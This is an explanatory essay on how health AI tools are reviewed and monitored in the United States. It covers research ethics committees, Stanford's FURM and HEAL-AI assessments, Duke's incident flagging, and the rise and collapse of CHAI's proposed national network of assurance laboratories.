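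Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, disputes Min-Fu Tsan's claim that single review has ended the delays. Pearce cites a multi-site study in which the median time from the first planning call to a central board's approval was 216 days. That figure presumably includes the researchers' own preparation, so it is weak evidence of how fast the board worked. Pearce's more useful example is a "Real-Time IRB" that cut turnaround from 63 days to 18.8, which suggests that a board can save a lot of time by changing how it works, whether or not it is central.

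### Committees that charge for their reviews

Single review also created more work for independent boards, which usually charge a fee and do not belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research. GAO found that the share of investigational drug research they reviewed rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The number of independent boards fell over the same period, as private equity investors helped merge many of them into a few large companies. The best known are WCG and Advarra.

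The worry is that a board earns more if it approves studies quickly and keeps its customers happy. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, one of three independent boards approved a study of a medical device that did not exist. That board later closed. GAO also registered a fictitious board with the federal office that oversees such boards. Fees may not have caused either failure, and three boards are too few to show how often boards approve such studies. However, Senator Warren's office (2023) said that private equity had made conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight worse.

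University boards also have conflicts of interest, because they review studies that bring their employer grants and prestige. *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research* recommends that members with a personal interest withdraw from a decision, but a whole board cannot withdraw over its university's financial interest. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that researchers are effectively captive to their own institution's board, which therefore has little reason to improve. IFP wants researchers to be able to choose among boards, including independent ones.

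Researchers who could choose their ethics committee would probably favour fast ones, because they can see how long a review takes more easily than how well it protects participants. The same would apply to vendors if an AI centre depended on their fees. Hospitals would be somewhat better customers, since they suffer when a tool fails, but a hospital that has already announced a new AI system may also prefer a reviewer who will approve it.

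Government inspection could counter this incentive, but there is little of it. The FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the other federal office aims for three or four routine ones a year. At that rate, even if inspectors took the 1,800 organisations in turn, they would visit each one about once every 13 years. Inspectors also check only whether boards follow the regulations. Neither agency has assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because there is no validated way to measure it. Penn Medicine's *The Problem*, which makes the case for a research consortium on the subject, calls such work long overdue. Studies have documented delays and inconsistency in local review, but there is no comparable evidence about the harm it prevents.

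### Committees and AI research

WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) examines how research ethics committees cope with studies that use or test AI. WHO considers many of them unprepared. Members are often volunteers, and even those who understand AI may not have time to examine an application properly, so review can become a formality. Others lack the technical knowledge to see the risks, and may have no access to training or money for outside advice. Committees at universities that invest heavily in AI are better placed than government committees in areas with little AI research, an inequality that Price also fears among hospitals.

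Committees also tend to see AI research too early, before a study starts, when they and the researchers may not yet know how the model will fail or which groups it will serve badly. Continuing review could catch these problems, but WHO says that committees often neglect it because they lack resources. Committees also have less time to correct an early mistake, because an AI product may get from research to market in as little as 12 months, while a drug can take a decade.

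One of WHO's cases concerns a tool to identify bacteria and fungi in microscope images. The researchers had 25,000 images from a university's teaching collection. The ethics committee asked how they would keep the tool out of clinical decisions during the study, and what safety standards should apply to its later use. WHO lists other questions the committee could have raised, including whether the tool would work for all groups of patients and how clinicians should confirm its answers, both of which a hospital would need to know before using it.

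Some research never reaches a public committee. Companies may not submit their studies, or may use an in-house or for-profit committee. WHO wants governments to check that these committees exercise independent judgement. When several committees review the same AI study, they may give conflicting instructions. WHO adds that research on social media may have no local site, which makes it hard to decide which committee should review it.

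WHO suggests giving research ethics committees more money, staff and training, adding members who know about AI ethics, and creating networks through which committees can consult one another. Countries with little AI research could set up one specialised national committee or share a regional one. Researchers could be required to submit an assessment of the data behind a model and its likely effects on society. Committees might use AI to reduce their workload, but WHO warns that a language model could miss a serious concern, and that researchers could use one to word an application so that it raises no concerns.

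Even with these improvements, WHO does not want research ethics committees to be a "catch-all". It warns that a wider mandate might overwhelm them and says that funders, journals, regulators and the committees that control access to data should share the work. WHO also mentions a possible specialised review committee "that does not yet exist". This sounds much like a health AI ethics centre, but WHO is concerned with research and does not say what powers such a committee would have or who would pay for it. WHO calls its proposals a starting point, and they rest largely on expert judgement and published criticism of research ethics committees.

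### A gate before a study, and a tool in daily use

A research ethics committee mainly decides whether a study may go ahead. It reviews a written protocol with a beginning and an end, and researchers must normally ask before changing it. A hospital, by contrast, may use an AI tool for years, while the vendor updates the model and staff find new uses for it. Each update or new use makes the initial approval less relevant. WHO accepts that a committee may be unable to measure how a model performs over time unless the researchers have already tested this and disclosed the results.

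Many AI tools never go before a research ethics committee, because a hospital that adopts one for ordinary care is not usually doing research. This would generally have been true of Epic's sepsis predictor, which, according to WHO, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while sending alerts for nearly one in five hospitalised patients. The line between research and ordinary improvement of care was hard to draw even before AI. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research*, which draws on Veterans Affairs projects, treats it as a defining problem. An AI centre would do better to base its remit on how a tool affects patients than on whether the project is labelled research.

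The case against repeated review is also weaker for AI. A second board that reads the same protocol mostly repeats the first board's work, but a second hospital that tests the same AI tool can find faults specific to its site. Twenty hospitals can share one good judgement on whether a vendor chose suitable training data, though each may need to test the tool on its own patients. The American experience suggests that someone must write down this division of labour, because hospitals that are unsure what a central review covers tend to repeat it.

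The data and safety monitoring boards used in many large clinical trials are a better model for monitoring than the ethics committee. Each board is a small group of independent experts who examine the results as they accumulate. The board sees results from every site and often has thresholds, set before the trial begins, at which it will consider recommending a halt. A note-drafting program could have a similar board, which would receive error counts from all the hospitals using the program and have a threshold, agreed in advance, for the rate of invented allergies at which hospitals should switch it off. However, trials end, and their sponsors pay for the monitoring. An AI tool would need its board for as long as hospitals used it, and the error counts would exist only if staff at each hospital kept checking notes against what patients had said.

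## Stanford's ethics assessments and other centres inside health systems

Several American health systems now have bodies that review AI tools meant for ordinary care and plan how to monitor them once they are in use, which research ethics committees mostly cannot do. Stanford Health Care, a multi-hospital system in California, has described its method in the most detail. Every AI system proposed for use there needs a Fair, Useful and Reliable Model (FURM) assessment. A university team, the Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for Artificial Intelligence (HEAL-AI), now carries out the ethical part.

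### One tool's path through Stanford

Peripheral arterial disease narrows the arteries that supply the legs. Many people learn they have it only at a late stage, when they may need an amputation. The designers of one tool at Stanford hoped to find such patients earlier with a model that uses health records to estimate a patient's chance of developing the disease within a year. If the score was above a certain level, an alert would prompt the patient's doctor to order a test that compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues published the reports on this tool, with the confidential figures removed, as a worked example in *Standing on FURM ground* (2024).

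A clinician, researcher or vendor can propose a tool to Stanford's data science team, which holds an intake interview and then coordinates an assessment in up to three stages. The first stage covers whether the tool is worth having, the second how to install it, and the third how to test and monitor it in use. Clinicians, data scientists, financial analysts and ethicists each write the part they know about.

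To estimate usefulness, the team simulated patients moving through a clinic and gave each outcome a value, with 1 for a healthy patient. A patient without the disease who took unnecessary medication scored 0.95, and one who had unnecessary surgery scored 0.7. Severe disease scored 0.68 with surgery and 0.6 without. The team then compared two ways of using the model and found a limit on each that a vendor's accuracy figures would not have shown. In one, nurses reviewed the model's predictions and referred patients to a specialist. If the specialist could see only two patients a day, there was almost no benefit in having nurses follow up more than three. In the other, alerts went straight to doctors, and the best model did better than flagging every patient only if doctors read more than 40% of the alerts.

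The financial projection was favourable, but a large share of the hospital's margin would come from testing people whom the model had wrongly flagged. The analysts warned that insurers might object, and found that profits would rise if the model flagged more patients.

The ethics reviewers doubted that the tool would reduce missed cases among patients who were not white men, which was one of its aims. Most of the patients it would screen were white, and there might be too few others to show whether it helped or harmed them. Nobody had decided what a safety test of the tool should involve, or who would track how doctors used it. The reviewers' report acknowledges that they interviewed only the design leads.

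The assessment nonetheless recommended going ahead with a plan for deployment and evaluation. The Data Science Executive Committee, which made the decision, backed the tool. Its members are leaders of the hospital system and the medical school, and it meets monthly to read the reports. The second-stage report then recommended a silent deployment, in which the model runs on real patients but staff do not see its output. If that goes well, a tool moves to a "loud" deployment, in which staff act on the results, sometimes as part of a randomised trial.

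### Six tools and the reasons for refusal

Callahan and colleagues report first-stage assessments of six tools, two of which went forward.

| Tool | Patients a year | One ethical concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | About 1,400 | Most patients screened would be white | Advanced |
| Documentation and billing codes for inpatients | About 35,000 | Higher bills for patients | Advanced |
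| Coronary calcium estimates from CT scans | About 5,800 | Unclear who would act on the scores | Did not advance; no reason given |
| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Might favour patients who already seek more care | Did not advance; nurses too costly for so few patients |
| Screening for a type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | Other patients might wait longer for heart tracings | Did not advance; too few patients for the cost |
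| Detecting sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | No test in a clinical setting | Did not advance; cost of missed cases too high against the benefits |

The process can stop a tool, but all three stated reasons concern costs. According to Callahan and colleagues, the projects that leaders favour help many patients, can sustain themselves financially, and raise ethical concerns that staff can monitor or fix by changing the workflow. If that pattern holds, an ethical objection will usually add conditions to a project and rarely end it. The billing tool, for example, went ahead although it might increase what patients pay.

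Five of the six tools in the table are fairly traditional clinical prediction or detection tools. When the team assessed GPT-4 for drafting replies to patients' messages, it looked only at the ethics and skipped the usefulness simulation and financial projection so that a pilot could start. This was presumably quicker, but it meant that a generative tool reached patients after a less complete assessment than the one done for a tool that predicts leg-artery disease.

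### What HEAL-AI adds

The artery-disease review relied on the people who had designed the tool, but HEAL-AI's procedure makes that less likely. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, the lab interviews eight to ten people about each tool, drawn from those who propose it, those who will use it, and current or former patients. The interviews cover the tool's benefits and burdens, privacy, consent, cost and bias, and the reviewers look especially for where the groups want different things.

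Patients also contribute through a standing panel. Stanford recruited 14 people, according to Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026), while HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* lists ten members. Some have had careers in computer science and others were new to AI. The lab trains and pays them. Four members receive a plain-English account of the tool, including what its proposers hope for and what is known about its performance, and then discuss possible problems on a video call. Later the whole panel can comment on the draft report, and a group of AI ethics experts checks it for gaps.

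The lab asks patients, among other things, how a predictive tool should balance false alarms against missed cases. That would have been a good question to ask about the artery-disease model, since the hospital stood to earn money from false alarms. Patients might readily accept an unnecessary blood pressure test, but they would judge it by the inconvenience and worry, not by the hospital's profit.

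The lab has published sample reports on three tools, and the reports are listed in HEAL-AI's *Resources*. The first tool helps radiologists write reports, the second is a scribe that summarises clinic visits, and the third uses language models to predict whether an appeal against an insurer's refusal will succeed and to draft the letter. The last two fall outside FDA review, so a centre such as HEAL-AI may provide the only ethical review they get.

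Its interviews have also fed into advice on what to tell patients. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises a proposal by Michelle Mello, a Stanford law and health policy professor who co-directs the lab, and her colleagues. They would decide whether to tell a patient about a tool based on how much physical harm it could do and whether the patient could act on the information. They think announcing every tool would overwhelm people, but that hospitals should still be open about their use of AI in general.

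Unlike a research ethics board, HEAL-AI has no veto. It reports to the same executive committee and says it sometimes helps the organisation refuse a tool.

There is less evidence about what the reviews have changed. The Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* quotes the news site STAT as reporting that patients had reshaped decisions on issues including alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws. These examples are encouraging, but the piece gives no count of the lab's recommendations or of how many the hospital adopted. Danton Char, an anaesthesiologist and the lab's other co-director, lists "outcome studies" among the things still to do, starting with whether recommendations lead to action, in his slides on work that ODSS, the data science office of the NIH, helped to fund.

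### Nobody has published a measured speed

HEAL-AI set a target of completing its ethical assessment within 30 days. After a year, Mello and her co-authors, who run the scheme, judged that patients had contributed "without compromising the timeliness of assessments". Neither Stanford nor the other health systems described here appear to have published measured review times or response times.

The 2024 staffing figures allow a rough estimate of how long an assessment takes. The data science team could complete one assessment stage a month and expected to have two under way at any time. By Little's law, the average time each item takes equals the average number in progress divided by the rate of completion, which gives about two months per stage. A finished report then waits an average of two weeks for the committee's next monthly meeting. If the later stages take as long as the first, a tool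 that goes through all three in sequence needs six months or more before it is fully installed, which is no faster than the imaginary national regulator with its six-month reviews.

Capacity may be a bigger constraint than speed. One stage a month is twelve a year, and the team aimed to take three to five projects through to deployment annually. A hospital with ten generative tools that each change four times a year would face 40 updates. Stanford may well have more staff now, and few updates would need a complete assessment, but somebody would have to decide which ones did. Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI* describes how HEAL-AI is trying to group tools that raise similar ethical problems so that it can write a "playbook" for each group. This could save effort, and it would also help other hospitals, particularly those that cannot afford their own lab.

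### Duke's reports of faults, and a shared scheme in Texas

Stanford's published material is mostly about the decision to adopt a tool, while Duke Health, in North Carolina, has put more emphasis on what happens after adoption. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, describe how Duke's AI Evaluation and Governance Program added an AI flag to the system that staff already used to report accidents and near misses. Economou belongs to the programme, so this account comes partly from Duke itself.

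If a nurse at Duke finds that a note-drafting program has recorded an allergy the patient does not have, the nurse files an ordinary safety report and marks it as involving AI. A clinician with AI expertise and a monitor from the governance team then join the usual investigation, along with the tool's two accountable owners, one for its clinical use and one for the model. They record how serious the event was and what caused it, and the two owners carry out the fix. Serious cases go to the programme's leaders. A separate database holds complaints that are not about safety, such as a tool being awkward to use, and dashboards show which tools and places have the most problems.

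This should get reports of faults to the right person sooner, but it does little for faults that nobody recognises. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and families often spot medical errors first, but patients usually cannot tell that AI played a part in their care, and staff do not always know either. The account of Duke's dashboards contains no figures, so it does not show how many events the flag has caught or how quickly Duke dealt with them.

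They recommend that the team overseeing a tool share no members with the team introducing it, if the hospital can manage that. Bryan Health, another of their examples, divides the work by subject. Five groups, covering clinical matters, IT and security, law, quality, and data analysis, each have a 12-question assessment, and a central group decides which tools need all five assessments. Bryan was still working out how to monitor tools after adoption.

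UT REAL Health AI is a larger effort that brings together the University of Texas System's health institutions. It received $25 million after a request to the state legislature. According to UT System's *UT REAL Health AI Launch*, one of its four workgroups oversees models throughout their use and is supposed to produce validation reports and standard documents and to monitor the models continuously. The other three run pilot projects, train staff and assess how ready each institution is.

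At Cohen's figure of $300,000 to $500,000 to vet each tool, $25 million would cover between 50 and 83 tools if the university spent it on nothing else, but the money also has to pay for the pilots and training. Sharing makes the money go further, since one institution's validation report may save another some work, and pooled monitoring could detect rare faults. These are reasons to expect good results, but UT System has so far listed what the workgroups will deliver and has not reported what they have found. It also does not say whether the model management group can order an institution to stop using a tool.

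### How many institutions involve an ethicist

The best-known programmes may not be typical. Idnay, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, surveyed leaders in an NIH-funded national network of medical research institutions. Of 36 institutions, 28 (78%) had a formal committee or task force for generative AI. Twenty-three (64%) reported involving ethical expertise in decisions about adopting it, 13 (36%) through an ethicist and ten (28%) through an ethics committee. Seven involved neither, and six respondents did not know.

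The sample limits these findings. The researchers invited 64 leaders, of whom 42 agreed to take part and 36 finished. If none of the 28 missing institutions had an ethicist or ethics committee, the share with either would drop to 36%. One person answered for each institution, and 15 of the 36 spoke only for a research centre, not for a hospital. All the institutions belonged to well-funded research networks, so community hospitals probably do worse. The answers are also old for this subject. *Environment Scan of Generative AI Infrastructure for Clinical and Translational Science* (2024) was out as a preprint by October 2024, when three-quarters of the institutions were still experimenting.

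The survey did not measure how involved ethicists were, which could range from having a vote to receiving an occasional email. Senior leaders took part in decisions at 94% of institutions, while nurses, patients and community representatives were much less involved. Patients took no part at institutions without a formal committee. Seven institutions had not evaluated the language models they had deployed, and no institution reported that generative AI had improved patient outcomes.

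More recent evidence is thinner but consistent with this. Rahimzadeh (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, reports on three focus groups held in May and June 2025 at the Texas Medical Center in Houston, a complex of more than 60 institutions. The 19 participants, who included clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates, said that AI tools were not checked systematically enough and that patients had little say. Rahimzadeh also notes that the centre's institutions have had few opportunities to learn from one another, which UT REAL Health AI hopes to change among its own members. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and only three participants were in the group on how staff use AI. Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, likewise write that American health organisations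 largely exclude patients from AI governance, though their own panel is meant to solve this problem.

### Whether an in-house centre can be independent

A centre inside a health system works for an organisation that usually wants its AI projects to succeed and may have paid for, built or announced the tool being assessed. Mello told STAT that it was easy for clinicians and managers to "fall in love with technological solutions", especially at a place like Stanford. Christopher Sharp, Stanford Health Care's chief medical information officer, has said that top executives sit on the governance committees themselves rather than delegating the work, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). This gives the committees authority, but it also means that the people who answer for the hospital's finances and strategy help decide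 whether an ethical concern is serious enough to stop a project.

The roles can also overlap within an individual assessment. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist, contributed to the assessment of the artery-disease tool, and Elsie Gyang Ross, the vascular surgeon, was the assessors' main source on how a clinic would use the model. Both had co-written earlier research on finding the disease with machine learning. Few people at Stanford would have known more about the subject, but a research ethics board would normally expect a member to withdraw from a decision about their own line of work.

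HEAL-AI is somewhat independent of the hospital because it is based in the university and gets part of its money from an outside funder, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute. But Stanford Health Care also pays for some of the work, and grants run out. The lab describes its method as coaching, in which it gives proposers feedback so that they can make the strongest case for their tool. Coaching probably leads to better tools, because proposers hear about problems while they can still fix them, but it is awkward for the lab to also judge the result. The conflict between roles is sharper at UT REAL Health AI, where one initiative chooses, pilots and oversees the tools, and has a commercial partner, Qualified Health, to deploy them.

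A centre might also exist mainly for show. In *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic discuss the charge of "ethics washing", in which an organisation announces principles and then does little about them. Mayo has responded with research into what patients and doctors want, specialised advisory groups and staff training. The team describe these as one institution's efforts, not best practice. They also note that ethics research gets little funding compared with the technology.

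The reply to these objections is that insiders have knowledge that outside reviewers lack. An outside reviewer with the vendor's file would not have known that Stanford's specialists could see only so many patients a day, or that false alarms would supply much of the financial margin. The information about the margin came from confidential accounts, which the hospital's finance department is unlikely to show to outsiders. According to Stanford Law School's account of the panel, patients who have spent a lot of time in a hospital can also point out where its routines go wrong. The assessors also published the finding about false alarms, even though it was embarrassing.

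This is a good argument for having insiders gather the evidence, but a much weaker one for letting them alone decide how to act on it, because someone with no stake in the tool could read the written findings. Rahimzadeh reports support for involving both insiders and outsiders. Participants wanted bioethicists inside development teams, and the study concludes that independent auditing is necessary. Without repeating the tests, an auditor could list the recommendations in each ethics report and check a year later which ones the hospital had followed. This would also answer the question on Char's slides.

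## The American plan for a national network of assurance laboratories

Few hospitals could afford an assessment team like Stanford's. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published in the medical journal JAMA in January 2024, proposes that they share laboratories instead. Nigam Shah of Stanford and John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic helped write it. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of hospitals, technology companies and others, tried to build the network with encouragement from senior health officials in the Biden administration, but at the end of 2026 it still does not exist.

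### The design

Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, which summarises the JAMA article, reports that researchers had counted more than 200 recommendations on how to report a model's performance or describe its data. But each study used its own measures, so a hospital could not easily compare two sepsis alarms. No national body applied the recommendations to the tools on sale. The laboratories would put tools through common tests, including software for billing, scheduling and other purposes outside FDA regulation, whether it came from a records vendor, another company or the hospital itself.

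Halamka and Cerrato (2024), in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, list five kinds of work for the network:

1. Measure a model's technical performance and look for bias.
2. Measure its performance separately in different groups of patients.
3. Study how usable the tool is in practice.
4. Simulate what would happen if a hospital acted on the model's output, given its policies and staff.
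5. Monitor the tool after adoption.

One laboratory can measure performance for everybody, because this mainly requires a good collection of patient records. The simulation is harder to share, because a laboratory in another state would have to ask each hospital for figures such as how many patients a specialist can see in a day. The result depended on that number in Stanford's similar work on the artery-disease tool.

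Test results would go into a national registry open to the public. The laboratories could also help developers correct faults such as bias. That would make the laboratories more useful, but one that helped repair a tool would then be judging its own work.

Monitoring is the most demanding task. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, told CHAI in March 2024 that somebody has to keep measuring a model, because its accuracy drifts, and follow patients for long enough to learn whether it was right (*Remarks by FDA Commissioner Robert M. Califf*). He said that no American health system could do this systematically once a patient had left hospital. A laboratory could check a note-drafting program against recordings of consultations, but it could not check a cancer prediction without knowing who later developed cancer. When the FDA requires a follow-up study of an ordinary medical product, the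 manufacturer pays for it, but nobody has that duty for a tool the FDA does not regulate.

Shah and his co-authors considered other arrangements, including government laboratories. A separate laboratory in every health system would put small hospitals at a disadvantage, and Halamka and Cerrato thought it ethically unsatisfactory for large AI developers to run commercial laboratories. The JAMA article recommends starting with a few laboratories that try different approaches, but CHAI announced about thirty.

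### How CHAI took up the idea

Brian Anderson, a former family doctor, helped found CHAI in 2021 while working at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The coalition began with eight organisations. By December 2025 it had more than 3,000, including about 220 health systems and 700 startups, according to Catholic Health World's *How can health care providers ensure that AI helps advance human flourishing* (2025). CHAI relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024, with Anderson as chief executive and Halamka as chair of the board. Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement obtained by Fierce Healthcare (*CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*).

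That March, Anderson expected the thirty or so laboratories to be running within the year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* (2024). In April, Massachusetts awarded $550,000 towards one at UMass Chan Medical School, in partnership with MITRE.

CHAI planned to certify the laboratories rather than run them. In October 2024 it completed draft certification rules, written with an American accreditation board and based on ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. A laboratory would need high-quality, representative data, competent staff and secure systems that protected the developer's intellectual property, and would have to disclose conflicts of interest. Anderson said that 32 sites were candidates and that CHAI would announce the first two by the end of the year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft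 framework to certify AI assurance labs*.

CHAI also had a working group on generative AI. According to its slides from December 2024, *Building Responsible AI that Serves All of Us*, the group aimed to produce a short set of criteria and measures that an independent evaluator could apply to programs that summarise clinical notes. The FDA does not review most such programs, so this would have filled a gap. But the first service that CHAI certified began with algorithms for heart failure, and CHAI's later work on generative tools has taken place outside any laboratory. In July 2026, for instance, it launched an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026).

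Federal officials encouraged the plan. Califf told CHAI that the FDA was considering a laboratory network, and that assessing health AI was "too large to be contained within the FDA". Micky Tripathi, who led health IT policy, and Troy Tazbaz, who ran the FDA's digital health centre, joined CHAI's board as non-voting members. Both resigned in July 2024. In September, Andrea Palm, the deputy health secretary, said her department would deliver a national network. Fierce Healthcare called the announcement a mistake, and Anderson said he did not know what it meant.

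None of this gave the laboratories a legal role. Tazbaz told Pink Sheet that the FDA had no authority to regulate them (*AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*). In its AI plan of January 2025, published days before the administration left office, the health department said only that it might consider whether rules would be appropriate.

### Large companies and their smaller rivals

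Critics in Congress objected to who was behind the network. At a hearing in May 2024, the Republican congresswoman Mariannette Miller-Meeks noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members of CHAI, and that Mayo, which had more than 200 AI deployments of its own, employed some of CHAI's leaders. She saw this as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the body that is supposed to regulate it. Later that year she and three Republican colleagues asked the health department to withdraw its support. Fox, in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*, quotes their letter as objecting to fee-based laboratories "comprised of companies that compete".

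A startup might have to submit its product to a hospital that was developing a rival one. Even if the laboratory treated the startup fairly, standards that required a lot of paperwork would be easier for Google to meet than for a company with ten employees. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that large corporations were using safety to seize the market. Her firm invests in startups, so it has an interest in the dispute too.

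Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* gives CHAI's replies. Anderson said the coalition had nothing to do with government regulation and that membership and testing were voluntary. According to CHAI, each company had only one seat in a working group, and startups outnumbered the large technology companies. Anderson said CHAI's model card, a standard label that describes a tool's purpose, data and known risks, did not require companies to reveal their intellectual property.

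The number of startups in CHAI is weak evidence either way. They may have joined to meet customers, as Anderson says, or because they feared that hospitals would not buy from non-members. Large companies also had influence outside the working groups. As founding partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reported to CHAI's directors. The critics do not appear to have named a CHAI standard that kept a smaller competitor out of the market, but they showed that the large members had the motive and opportunity to write rules in their own favour, which is a reason to change who writes them.

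### Who pays, and who sees the results

A laboratory paid by developers would have the same incentive to please its customers as an independent research ethics board. CHAI's rules dealt with part of this problem. Anderson told Healthcare Dive that CHAI would verify that laboratories had no financial connection with the developers whose models they tested, but a testing fee is itself a financial connection. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations met to discuss the plan and were still asking who the main customers would be and who would pay for the tests.

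In 2025 CHAI certified its first service, from the software company BeeKeeperAI. It would let developers run their models on patient records from two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, without either side seeing the other's confidential material. The service described in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* differed from the earlier plan in several ways.

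| Feature | CHAI's plans in 2024 | The BeeKeeperAI service at its launch |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 30 laboratories | One service, starting with heart failure |
| Payment | Undecided | The developer pays |
| Results | Open to the public | The developer decides whether to publish |
| Conflicts of interest | No financial links between laboratory and developer | Disclosures and agreements; Mount Sinai had invested in BeeKeeperAI |
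| Local validation | Laboratories would complement it | Not available |
| Models under test | Not applicable | None, and none in the pipeline |

Mount Sinai's investment in the testing company gave the hospital a reason to want satisfied customers, though not a stake in any particular model. A more serious weakness is that developers need not publish their results. Suppose a poor model has a 20% chance of passing a laboratory's test by luck. A developer that tries five laboratories has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one pass, and can publish only that one. Anderson had predicted that CHAI's members would want standardised laboratories so that developers could not pick the most lenient. Standardisation would help, but hospitals would learn about the failures only if developers had to publish every result.

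Michael Blum, BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, said that a simple validation might take a week, which is fast enough for a model that changes every three months. However, the developer chooses when to pay for a test, so a hospital could be reading a report on a version it no longer runs. Blum attributed the lack of customers to the fact that some developers did not yet have a finished model, while others had begun to sell theirs and could run into trouble if they validated it again. Tools already reaching patients were therefore among the least likely to be tested.

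### Testing in Boston for a hospital in Santa Fe

Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) points out that an algorithm trained on patients in Boston may not work in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Califf likewise said that hospitals need to validate AI in the setting where they use it. This need for local validation is a problem for a national network, though Califf supported the idea of one.

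CHAI did not dispute this. One of its slides carries the words "All Models are Local", and its *Building Trust in Health AI* presents the laboratories as a complement to local validation and monitoring. CHAI hoped that spreading the laboratories around the country would give each hospital access to results from patients like its own. In 2025 it had candidate laboratories in the Upper Midwest, on the East Coast and in the Southeast, but none in the Mountain West, the Pacific Northwest or the Southwest, so the hospital in Santa Fe would not have had one in its region.

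A laboratory outside the hospital, even a nearby one, would miss most site-specific faults, but it could find faults in the tool itself on behalf of every customer. This could save hospitals a lot of repeated work, as long as they did not treat a good report as proof that the tool would work on their own wards.

That assumes they can do the remaining work. Sanford Health, which operates 48 medical centres in the Midwest, has its own committee and data team to check new tools. David Newman, the chief medical officer of its virtual care service, told Axios that this takes a lot of resources and is hardly sustainable for smaller systems. Anderson admitted in October 2024 that CHAI had not worked out how poorer health systems could afford to monitor tools after adopting them.

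### Paragon's alternative

The Paragon Health Institute, a conservative think tank that favours market-based health policy, would spend the money on monitoring instead. Its paper *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* accepts that the FDA's review before sale is not enough for AI, but argues that a second, more extensive round of testing would duplicate that review at great expense and increase the advantage of rich health systems.

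Paragon is concerned with unpredictability, by which it means that a device can give different outputs for identical inputs. It would monitor a device only if the device was unpredictable and posed a medium or high risk of harm. The method would depend on the cause:

- Some devices contain no built-in randomness but adapt as they take in new data. The manufacturer's original test data would serve for repeated tests, at intervals that lengthen if the results stay stable.
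- Other devices, including those built on large language models, vary by design. Hospitals would collect information about their errors, safety events and declining performance, largely from electronic health records.

Hospitals using the same device would pool summary figures in a shared registry, which would compare sites and send alerts to the manufacturer, the hospitals and, where appropriate, the FDA. Taking part would be voluntary. Paragon expects manufacturers and hospitals to join because they fear lawsuits, and hospitals also because they want to protect patients.

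The registry is the best part of the proposal because it would give hospitals both the pooled and the separate results they need, and it would spread warnings faster than laboratory reports that hospitals have to look up.

Paragon defines the problem too narrowly, though. The algorithm that scored Black patients as healthier than they were could have done so with perfect consistency, and Paragon's scheme would not count a consistent error as unpredictability. Retesting on the original data is similarly limited, because an unchanged model will give the same answers as before even if the hospital's patients have changed completely. Hospitals would have to add their own test data, which Paragon allows but does not require.

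The proposal also deals with medical devices. The FDA has authorised no generative devices, so Paragon's scheme would currently miss the generative tools that hospitals use. This also weakens Paragon's complaint about duplication, because a laboratory that tested a note-drafting program would not be repeating any FDA review. Paragon promises low costs, but its next steps include working out how to pay for the scheme.

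### The reversal of 2025

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the laboratory plan collapsed near the start of Donald Trump's second term, in early 2025, but he did not blame the new administration. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to oversee many more. After similar conversations elsewhere, CHAI decided that hospitals wanted help with the tools they already had more than tests of tools they might buy. Anderson later called the laboratories a misstep.

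CHAI took months to make this clear. In April 2025 it issued a handbook for certifying laboratories, and in June Anderson assured members that the laboratories were "not dead". That month CHAI named four companies as "assurance resource providers". One of them, Signal1, sells a system that hospitals can use to track their own AI tools. Hospitals need such systems, but they don't independently test whether a vendor's product works.

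In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, Califf's successor at the FDA, attacked CHAI in Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that the previous administration had given CHAI and its backers in big technology companies the power to regulate startups. They said the department would let no private group act as a government-backed regulator and would not make taxpayers fund laboratories it could not hold accountable. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, called CHAI a cartel. In December, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*, O'Neill added that companies could talk to the department directly without paying dues to anyone.

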